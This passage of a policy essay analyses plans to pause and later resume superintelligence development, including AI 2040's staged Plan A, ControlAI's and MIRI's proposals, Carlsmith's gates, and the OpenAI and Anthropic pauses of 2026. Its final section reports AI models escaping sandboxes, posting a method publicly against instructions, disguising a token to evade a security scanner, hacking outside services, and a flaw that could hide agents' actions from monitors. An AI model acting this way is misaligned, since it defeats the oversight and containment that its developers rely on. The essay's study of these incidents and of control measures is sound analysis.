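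Renunciation would also have to last. If the ban had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a century. People who favour renunciation therefore have to accept permanent restrictions on chips and probably on research, or expect later generations to lose interest in building superintelligence.

Some of the strongest supporters of a halt do not want humanity to give up superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky repeated his demand for an open-ended halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. But Bostrom reads the two as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, with the help of people genetically engineered to be far more intelligent, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. MIRI, which Soares leads, wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human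 systems. On this view, letting a pause become permanent by default would be a serious loss, though a much smaller one than extinction.

How bad it would be to abandon superintelligence by default also depends on whether withholding a cure counts as harm. One commenter on LessWrong argued that delayed medical progress is only a missed benefit, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Another replied that a government that blocks research by force is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Abandonment by default resembles both cases. Nobody would have decided to withhold the cure, but governments would still be enforcing the ban, so they could hardly claim they had merely failed to help.

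## Plans for resuming in stages

Bostrom's basic model treats the launch of superintelligence as one decision, but governments could split it into many smaller ones. They would permit slightly more capable systems, study them, and decide whether to permit the next increase. Each step needs a limit on what developers may build, a test for when to raise it, someone to judge the result, and a rule for what happens if the result is bad.

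Resuming in stages could let people learn from weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Suppose the tests at each stage have a 50% chance of revealing a flaw that would later be catastrophic. The tests at one stage would miss it half the time, but the tests at five stages would all miss it only about 3% of the time. This assumes that the results at each stage are independent and that the flaw is already there to find. If the flaw appears only above a certain level of ability, or if the system hides it, extra stages help much less.

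More steps also mean more chances to refuse. If two governments must both approve each step, and each independently approves 90% of the time, they get through ten steps without a refusal only 12% of the time. But if they vote again a year after each refusal, ten yearly steps take about 12 years on average instead of ten. Occasional refusals therefore add little delay, and the serious danger to such a plan is a government that keeps refusing.

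### What a ceiling would limit

The limit at each step could be a cap on compute or a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be. A fixed compute cap allows increasingly capable systems as training methods improve, while a capability ceiling stays equally strict.

Capability ceilings are harder to enforce than compute caps. Developers can't measure a system's abilities properly until they have trained it, so they might overshoot the ceiling before anyone knows. A system might deliberately do badly on a test. Users can also make an approved system more capable by connecting it to better software.

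An AI's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told the legal site Lawfare that Anthropic's model Fable might already beat the best humans at some tasks, but definitely not at all of them. By the time an AI matches top experts in every field, it will probably be far ahead of them in several. A ceiling at "top human level" would therefore need separate, lower limits for dangerous skills such as hacking.

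### AI 2040, stage by stage

AI 2040 is the most detailed plan of this kind. It is written as a story in which the US government makes good choices, so some entries in the table's last column follow from the plan's logic rather than from events in the story.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | If the evidence is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2029 | US and Chinese governments | Alarming incidents, and ways to check on each other | No deal, and the race goes on |
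| Chips move to inspected sites, about 2030 | The same governments | Sales records, inspections, monitoring devices | The deal breaks down, and the newest data centres go |
| Ceiling rises, early 2030s | Both governments together | Published research and safety cases | The ceiling stays, or they ban a method |
| Stop at top human level, mid-2030s | Both governments together | Doubt that anyone could contain a smarter system | They stop lower down |
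| Alignment work | Governments, advised by researchers and AI systems | Explanations or proofs of how systems behave | The stop continues, indefinitely if necessary |
| Handover of some state functions, about 2040 | Human governments | Near-certainty that the systems are aligned | People keep those functions |
| Superintelligence, 2040 in the story | Largely the aligned AI systems | A method that will work for superintelligence | They wait, until 2100 if necessary |

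#### The agreement and the inspections

In the story, AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the winner has five options.

- *Plan D*: race ahead as fast as possible.
- *Plan C*: slow down by a few months, using up some of America's lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months.
- *Plan B*: slow down and also hold China back, by means that range from export controls to military strikes.
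- *Plan A*: slow down under a verified deal with China.
- *Plan S*: shut AI development down.

The president chooses Plan A. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That is plausible while China is behind, but a Chinese government that expected to overtake the United States would have less reason to sign. Even this plan includes an early pause, with large-scale AI research stopping for about six months in 2029.

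Kokotajlo now partly regrets making everything wait for China. He told Lawfare that the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it first put a good version of the rules into force at home, and that many Americans want regulation whatever China does. His team published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August 2026, and he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to Timewell (2026), a guide to the plan for business executives.

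Once the deal is in force, the two governments would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that both can inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private, while those that train new models would publish almost everything they do. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, with no global regulator. Other countries would get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but no real vote. In practice, the same two governments would decide as under the MIRI agreement.

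Under the plan, the governments would also agree that if the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, because the added computing power would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. A last stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal might therefore take five weeks after a decade of building data centres. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests two ways to make the destruction possible. Each government could hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or each could build its data centres in a third country (the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example), where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

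Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they learned that the planners had picked Canada as an easy target. The switches look more practical, though each government would have to trust that the other could not trigger them by mistake.

#### Raising the ceiling

Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training more capable systems in the early 2030s, and the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Both must agree to any increase, so a deadlock leaves the ceiling in place. The plan therefore works like an open-ended ban on everything above it.

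The evidence for each rise comes mostly from published research. Scientists anywhere could study how a company trained its system, argue that a method was unsafe and press governments to ban it. The next step would therefore depend on public argument rather than an exam score. Public argument is harder to game but also harder to settle, and two governments could read the same research and disagree.

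Kokotajlo thinks developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design.

#### The stop at the level of top experts

In AI 2040, the governments stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession. AI 2040 argues that people could keep such systems contained and closely watched, so that even misaligned ones could do only limited harm. It doesn't expect this to work for superintelligence, which is why the governments stop there.

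The stop limits how capable each system can be, but companies may still run more copies. The economy therefore grows so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year. They also want to stay roughly level with each other, since if two economies started at the same size, one growing by 150% a year would be nine times as large after ten years as one growing by 100%. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. A public dividend supports everyone, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Many economists and commentators find these numbers the least believable in the plan, though the stages could work with much slower growth.

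Rapid progress with AI held at the ceiling would weaken the case for going beyond it soon. If expert-level AI cured most diseases, Bostrom's model would favour a longer wait. Workers who had lost their jobs but received a large dividend might also see little reason to risk building superintelligence. AI 2040 counts these benefits as a way to maintain public support for the deal, but they could equally lead the public to prefer never going further.

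#### The alignment work

The governments then use the expert-level systems to study alignment. This is partly circular, because people would be learning how to build trustworthy systems from systems they don't yet trust. AI 2040 tries to solve this problem in steps.

1. Researchers get whatever useful work they can from the contained systems.
2. They use it to build systems of about the same ability that are honest and cooperative, at least in ordinary situations.
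3. They set vast numbers of these to work on alignment.
4. That research produces a new kind of system whose behaviour people can understand thoroughly, or even prove things about.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one calendar year. That figure probably overstates how much they would speed up the research, because some experiments take a fixed time, and people would still have to check the conclusions at human speed or trust other AI systems to check them.

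The governments also have to settle what the systems should value, and how far they should obey a government rather than follow the wishes of humanity. This would be one of the most important decisions in the plan, and no single person or body would make it. Alexander expects each country to choose values for its own systems or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems to then bargain over conflicts.

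According to 80,000 Hours, the stop may continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. AI 2040 could therefore also end with superintelligence abandoned by default, though people would have expert-level AI, which is much more capable than the AI they would have under the MIRI agreement.

#### The handover and superintelligence

Once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments would give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of the state. Presidents and party leaders would still run ordinary policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. This is meant to remove the dangers that make waiting risky, such as war or a collapse of the deal.

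This is probably the hardest step to undo. An AI that can refuse an order to launch missiles could also refuse an order to give them back, so people would have to know in advance that it would be willing to return them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, wanted a slower handover than the one in the story. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also favors a slower handover.

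After the handover, the AI systems have a large say in when to build superintelligence. In the story they start almost at once, in 2040, but Alexander writes that this is "just for narrative flow" and that he would give them until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure. No rule in the plan ends the stop in 2040. Alexander also writes of spending about ten years with the expert-level systems, which would run past 2040 if the stop began in the mid-2030s.

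The starting date is flexible too. The story assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Larsen, who led the project, thinks that date is about as likely to be too early as too late, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner. Ngo suggested removing all the dates because readers would fixate on 2040. thezvi replied that critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates.

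With or without dates, the plan is unusual because it lets AI systems decide when to build superintelligence. The last big decision people make for themselves is the handover. They can leave the timing to systems that know more than they do if they have judged alignment correctly, but if they are wrong, a slow approach to superintelligence won't help them, because they have already given up the power to stop it.

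### Why neither a race nor a very long stop

AI 2040 rejects Plan D mainly on the grounds that people would lose control of the systems. Kokotajlo's other worries, in order, are extreme concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. He also rejects Plan C's idea that a pause of about three months would be enough. He argues that safety measures take time as well as money, and that anyone developing at maximum speed may be unable to build an aligned superintelligence, much as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts.

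They have other worries about a stop of many decades: treaties break down, secret projects advance and cheaper chips make inspection harder. Alexander adds that the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay, all of which AI might help prevent. Considering this last argument alone, he thinks waiting decades would be justified but waiting centuries would not.

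These arguments are in some tension with the stop in the mid-2030s. If treaties are too fragile for a 50-year halt today, they may be too fragile for an indefinite stop in 2036, when a breakdown would be more dangerous because companies would already have systems that could automate AI research. The plan addresses this risk by destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. That would remove much of the extra computing power, but not the expert-level systems, which could still run in smaller numbers on the older chips.

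The AI Futures Project hasn't ruled out that a shutdown would be better. In a discussion under its announcement, one reply on the team's behalf calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The discussion was mainly about how people would use the additional decades. One participant wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, arguing that nobody should make an irreversible choice while drunk or tired, and that humanity is in a similar state compared with what it could become. The reply was that raising most people's intelligence would take at least 30 years, and probably more than 60, even if AI development stopped completely, and that smarter people might simply race faster.

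Another participant preferred a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips but lets methods improve, and thought it could gain 15–30 years in many cases. This version would leave less computing power available if the deal collapsed, but it would also make the expert-level systems wanted for alignment research scarcer.

### Other plans in stages

*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Each begins with institutions rather than a new level of AI.

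1. *Safety*. Governments pass national rules to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They license advanced AI development and prohibit systems that improve other AIs, can break out of their environment, or have no reliable limits on what they might do.
2. *Stability*. Countries agree on an international system to keep those rules from collapsing under rivalry, with an oversight commission and a joint research laboratory.
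3. *Flourishing*. Researchers develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure and predict what an AI can do, and use it to build transformative AI that people control.

Under ControlAI's plan, national controls must come before the international system that depends on them, and that system must be stable before anyone builds transformative AI. The national rules are meant to provide the 20 years this takes, and nothing requires governments to resume when that time is over. ControlAI would also keep development well below AI 2040's ceiling until the science exists, whereas AI 2040 needs expert-level systems to produce that science. The choice between the two plans depends on whether such systems would be trustworthy enough to help, and AI 2040 and MIRI differ on the same question.

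A practical advantage of ControlAI's order of phases is that governments could easily agree on when the second has begun, because they can tell whether a treaty or an inspectorate exists. The start of the third is harder to recognise, because stability becomes apparent only over time. The plan also describes what must exist before people build powerful AI more clearly than it describes who would approve a particular system.

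The six-stage scenario in Appendix C of the MIRI agreement is mainly a plan for entering a pause. In AI 2040, much of what the first four stages cover happens in about a year, partly through telephone calls between the American and Chinese leaders. One reader thought this was too personal a way to settle limits on AI. Appendix C is more realistic on this point because it would give officials time to build secure channels and test their methods before anything important depended on them.

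MIRI's plan gives far less detail about leaving a halt, since its last two stages don't include a ceiling that could be raised or a test for resuming. Governments could in principle enter a halt by MIRI's route and leave it by AI 2040's. But the MIRI agreement would restrict research and keep training below a low cap, so governments would have to loosen both limits before they could start resuming in stages.

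### What inspectors could not check

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she called AI 2040's Plan A the most comprehensive vision of how things could go really well if AI progress is fast and alignment is very difficult. She was most enthusiastic about its research transparency because she had just spent months collecting information from AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control.

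Her team had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question by its connection to that risk. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a very small group at METR could see the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published version. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If the research were public, outsiders could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about and see for themselves whether a company was following a rule.

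But Cotra calls full transparency "a very tall order". The companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for more limited transparency that relies on outside auditors. That would weaken every later stage of AI 2040, because the public argument about whether to raise the ceiling would become a private one among auditors, companies and officials.

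Inspectors can count chips and confirm which training method a company used, but even complete transparency cannot guarantee that a government will act on what they find. If auditors reported a serious warning sign six months before an election, a president might still approve the next increase. AI 2040 describes poor decisions by governments and companies as a bigger danger than secret projects, and one branch of its scenario explores what happens if officials approve a flawed safety case.

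Transparency is also hard to reverse, because a published training method, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed. The authors roughly estimate that two-thirds of new methods would leak to secret projects under full transparency, compared with one-seventh if researchers worked in sealed facilities. They accept the leaks because they think public scrutiny would produce better rules, and they would limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new methods. That trade is reasonable while a dangerous system needs enormous numbers of chips, but it would look much worse if somebody published a method that needed only a few.

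### Danger at the ceiling

Several critics think the stop in the mid-2030s comes too late. One reader could not take seriously the idea that people could live with millions of human-level AI systems for ten years and still have a free choice about handing over power. By then, the systems would do most of the work, advise voters and politicians, and carry out much of the research on their own safety. A government might formally be able to switch them off but be unable to do so without wrecking the economy.

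AI 2040 partly anticipates this. It calls for many companies in several countries to have comparable systems, so that no single one becomes indispensable, and for publishing how developers train them, to expose hidden loyalties. Those measures make it less likely that one company or model takes over, but they do little about dependence on AI as a whole, which would grow with every year at the ceiling.

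Soares calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably get wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is likely to be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people who had come that far would be unlikely to listen.

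Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if governments carried out Plan A, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He defends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell puts their estimate at 3–15% and gives a 25–50% chance to an unrestrained race.

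Some readers reject the premise instead. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start, because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Anyone who agrees with him has no reason to accept the drawbacks of any plan in this section.

### When every step looks small

Resuming in stages can lead people to build a system they would have refused to build in a single step. At each stage, they decide whether a system slightly more capable than the last is acceptable, and the last one has usually caused no disaster. The benefits of the next stage are easy to see, but the danger may appear only several stages later.

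One reader of AI 2040 described how this might look to a regulator. An Indian company publishes a method that is supposed to make its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the system has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it. Meanwhile, the American regulator is busy with complaints about biased models in Europe, persuasive ones in Brazil and a floating data centre that harms fish. The ceiling may have moved even though nobody has clearly broken it, and no one has time to find out.

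Small risks also add up. Suppose the governments approve any step with a risk of catastrophe below 1%. After 30 such steps, the total risk could be as high as 26%. To keep the total below 5%, they would have to hold each step below about 0.17%, which is far less than any test available today could measure. This calculation overstates the total risk if the steps share the same danger, since surviving one then makes the next one safer, but understates it if risk rises with ability, as most people who support a pause expect.

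Drafters could limit the total risk when the plan begins and count the risk of each approved step against that limit. They could also require a new decision at a few capability levels fixed in advance, where governments would compare the proposed system with the one they started from rather than with last year's. AI 2040 includes a similar stop, at a level everybody knows beforehand. The stop's weakness is that the people deciding whether to go past it would be richer, more dependent on AI and more used to approving new systems than the people who set it.

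Soares nevertheless sees some hope in increasing AI capabilities in stages. If the evidence along the way were alarming enough, he thinks world leaders might switch from Plan A to Plan S, which he considers more likely to succeed. They would have to recognise the warning in time and give up systems their economies had come to rely on.

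## Restraint that can be lifted and reimposed

Soares hopes that world leaders would return to a full stop if a staged restart went badly, but they could do so only if nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. Lifting a restriction and undoing a restart are separate problems, and drafters can solve one without the other. Governments have found the whaling ban very hard to lift, but if they lifted it and regretted it, they could reimpose it and lose only the whales killed in between. A government could take just a day to lift a rule against publishing a dangerous training method, but it could never make people forget the method once it was published.

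### What nobody can take back

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company lets people download them, copies may sit on any number of private computers, and a later ban would not reach most of those copies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI ask how widely capable models could spread before a worldwide stop became infeasible. They also point out that if a little extra training could make a released model dangerous, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips.

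Published methods are just as hard to recall. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a faster way to train small language models. It had been told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the method on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in a public training contest had already seen it. Six record-setting entries in a row cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. This method was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread the same way.

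The economic dependence that critics of AI 2040 fear would also be hard to undo, and companies may come to depend on AI for their security too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". It could then hardly switch off all its models without stopping most of that work.

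Suppose a council thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If monitors have an 80% chance of noticing the danger in time, and a stop then has a 90% chance of working, the remaining risk is 10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 2.8%. If the developer has already released the weights, a stop will probably fail, and the risk stays near 10%. The same evidence might therefore justify running the system on inspected chips but not releasing its weights. With superintelligence, the chance that a stop works could be close to zero, because the system might prevent people from switching it off. The ability to stop again is therefore most useful in the stages before superintelligence.

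### An off switch before a decision to use it

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" for AI development before they agree on whether to use it. The off switch consists of the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if necessary. They suggest this authority could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still support an off switch, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism. MIRI adds that building it could take years, which is a good reason to start before everyone is convinced.

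The switch could have several levels, from shutting down one rogue system to imposing a long moratorium on all advanced development. A first version might cover only the United States. Even that would require much better monitoring than governments have today.

- Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, including those in military facilities.
- They would need to tell forbidden training from ordinary use, preferably without reading private data. Power use and the connections between chips might give some of this away.
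- Chips would need seals or built-in devices that reveal tampering.
- Governments would need an estimate of the "breakout time", which is how long a country would take to do something forbidden once it decided to cheat.

The authority must be able to act within the breakout time. If a country could train a dangerous system in three months and a council needed six to agree on a response, the switch would be useless. Breakout times will shrink as chips and methods improve, so a switch that works in 2030 may be too slow by 2040.

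Nobody has designed such a switch in detail. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, and one of those they mark as especially important is what the off switch should look like. They would lift a halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and they mostly leave for later the question of what to do in the meantime. Their comparison of strategies lists "not a complete strategy" as one of a halt's drawbacks.

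The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter that Larsen and his colleagues discuss, likewise asked for tools to set the pace of development rather than for a stop now. Anthropic also says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Someone who wants a slightly slower race and someone who wants a thirty-year stop could both support building such tools. Their shared support makes the tools easier to get built, but they would disagree as soon as anyone proposed using them.

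### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for this approach in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Safety research takes time, he argues, and in some realistic scenarios developers who race won't have enough of it, so everyone will die or lose power. In his view, someone who accepts this but rejects every form of restraint is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He therefore thinks the case is quite strong for "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if the evidence gets worse.

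Carlsmith also thinks rivals may find it easier to wait than people assume. Suppose a government expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the government has a reason to race too. If the rival is waiting, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the government will probably do better to wait. Each side then wants to do what the other does, and reliable inspections might be enough to keep both waiting. But a false rumour could end a pause, since a government that believed its rival had restarted would have a reason to restart as well. Carlsmith grants that none of this would restrain a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

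#### Gates instead of one pause

Carlsmith objects to the idea of a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers a series of gates, similar to the plans for resuming in stages, where the power to stop developers remains in place after each gate.

He would not set the standard for passing a gate as high as a formal proof or near-total agreement among experts, because waiting has its own risks. He puts each person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. His death rate is much lower than the 2.5% in Bostrom's model and closer to the actual death rate, so it suits a short pause better. But researchers can't yet measure a change of one percentage point in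 the risk from AI, so a council applying his rule would still have to rely on judgement.

The standard might also have to change if unapproved projects were catching up. At the pace of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Adjusting the standard would then make sense, but the option gives a government that wants to resume a reason to exaggerate what its rivals are doing.

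#### Approval between rivals

Carlsmith thinks gates could work within one country much as aircraft safety rules do. A company would show its safety case to a regulator that builds no AI itself and keeps the company's secrets. He thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. If American developers had to explain their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would expect those methods to reach China. Any secret project could then use them, which would shorten the time a pause could last.

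The governments could share everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage in methods even if cooperation later broke down. They could approve nothing, which would be easier to administer but would leave no way to end the pause. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools might one day check a safety case without revealing the methods behind it, though he doesn't claim anyone knows how. If ending the pause requires both governments' consent, this problem could be as serious as alignment, because researchers might find a safe method that its owner refuses to show to the people who have to approve it.

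#### What brakes cost

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve aircraft without owning an airline, but no neutral body exists above rival states, so the coalition that enforces restraint may build the most powerful AI itself. He also fears that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments, and thinks some people in AI safety have been unwilling to admit this trade-off. A badly designed restriction could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or expose society to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

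To limit abuse, he suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and adding sunset clauses, though a deadlock over renewal would then remove the brakes.

Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also thinks a pause is fairly unlikely to become permanent by default, because he expects too much evasion for restraint to last. He considers a pause of at least a few years enforceable but seriously doubts that one lasting decades would be, mainly because governments can't easily check whether a rival is improving its AI methods.

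### How a way back changes the decision

If a council can stop development again, a mistaken approval need not be final, so the council can reasonably approve a small step on weaker evidence. But the restart then needs its own default rule for whether permission continues or ends if the council deadlocks.

Suppose two governments watch a system after a restart. Each has an 80% chance of recognising real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, independently of the other.

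| | Stops a dangerous system | Stops a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to stop | 64% | 1% |
| Either can stop | 96% | 19% |

Drafters could let either government stop a system by making permission expire, instead of the ban. Each approval would lapse after, say, a year unless both governments renewed it, so a deadlock would restore the pause. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, either government could veto lowering a raised cap again for more than 30 days.

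Letting either government stop a system is safer, but it makes needless stops more likely. If each yearly review had a 19% chance of stopping a safe system, the chance of at least one needless stop in ten years would be 88%. Companies would hesitate to invest, and officials who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real one. Barnett and Scher list how to balance false alarms against missed dangers as an open question.

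Having a way to reverse course could also make people careless. In the earlier example, monitoring and a working switch cut a 10% risk to 2.8%. If the council approved systems with a 36% chance of being dangerous because it relied on the switch, the remaining risk would be back at 10%. The switch could also be misused. Barnett and Scher mention that officials might use it to seize power and that a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other AI systems.

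Even with an off switch, someone has to decide when to resume. If a government never trusts the evidence, the pause can still last indefinitely.

### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work and later restarted most of it. Much of this work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

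| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Grounds for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported 20 July | A model evaded its restrictions | Internal use of that model | New safeguards caught more of the earlier misbehaviour | Not given |
| OpenAI, reported 18 August | Hugging Face attack, and signs of a new model's hacking ability | RL training of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
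| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Models reached the internet and other systems during tests | Cybersecurity tests and riskier RL | New safeguards, with further checks for some RL | Several weeks, longer for some RL |
| OpenAI, September | A model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | Attempted break-outs, then repairs | 11 days |

In each case, the company itself decided when to resume, and neither company reported that anyone outside had to approve.

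#### What the companies tested

The July case involved the model that had posted its method on GitHub. In another task, it had split a password-like token into pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that could halt a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access based on these results.

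Replaying known failures shows whether they have been fixed, but it cannot reveal new kinds of failure. OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The same month, other OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

After that attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. The company also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training and tests continued. According to Axios'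 *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company always meant to release Astra, so the open question was when it would resume.

On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run. It started the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place by then. The company also reported that Astra never attacked decoy targets in a test where an older model had done so 56% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they were only indirect evidence about the system OpenAI was about to train, because the largest run was meant to produce future versions of Astra.

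Under OpenAI's new monitoring, staff are expected to pause an activity if the system raises its most serious alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The default is therefore to stop when staff are unsure, as it would be under a permission that expires. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

Anthropic's conditions for its remaining paused work were the easiest to check. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on 31 August that most RL had resumed. Some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until an updated detector was ready. Anthropic had also resumed the outside cybersecurity tests, after a pause that Reuters put at several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company did so before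 finishing its full investigation. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of such severe misalignment, and that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance is still difficult.

#### How the September pause ended

About three weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI stopped again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

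This was a better test than replaying old failures, because the agents could discover new ones. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that take effort to exploit, and in July a model had spent an hour looking for one.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no announcement to object to for twice as long as the pause had lasted. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had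 fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

#### Promises to stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge from its safety policy. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, and in November it announced the delay to its next model. So a company may pause without having promised to, but it can also withdraw such a promise when competition makes it harder to keep.

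OpenAI says it will slow or stop whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and cites its summer pause as an example. In September it proposed that a safety case should come before further frontier training runs. A binding rule to that effect would reverse the present default, under which training goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The rule would make much less difference if the company that wrote the safety case also decided whether to accept it.

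### From weeks to decades

A company that pauses its own work knows where its computers are, can order its staff to stop, and needs no treaty or rival's consent. States would have to find each other's chips, agree on what the evidence meant, and maintain that agreement through changes of government. OpenAI's managers could impose a second pause within weeks of lifting the first because the same people were still in charge. Two governments that had lifted a pause might have to negotiate its return while their companies were already racing.

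The triggers also differed from those of a long pause. OpenAI could find and correct a configuration error, and Anthropic could review a risky environment by hand. A long pause would last until researchers found a way to align superintelligence, and nobody can say which fix would be enough.

Short pauses also require little sacrifice. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and the engineers, chips and investors are still there afterwards. After twenty years, many of the people who knew how to build these systems would have retired, and others would have built careers on enforcing the ban. A few weeks are too short to test either Carlsmith's fear that restraint would leak or the opposite fear that it would become permanent by default.

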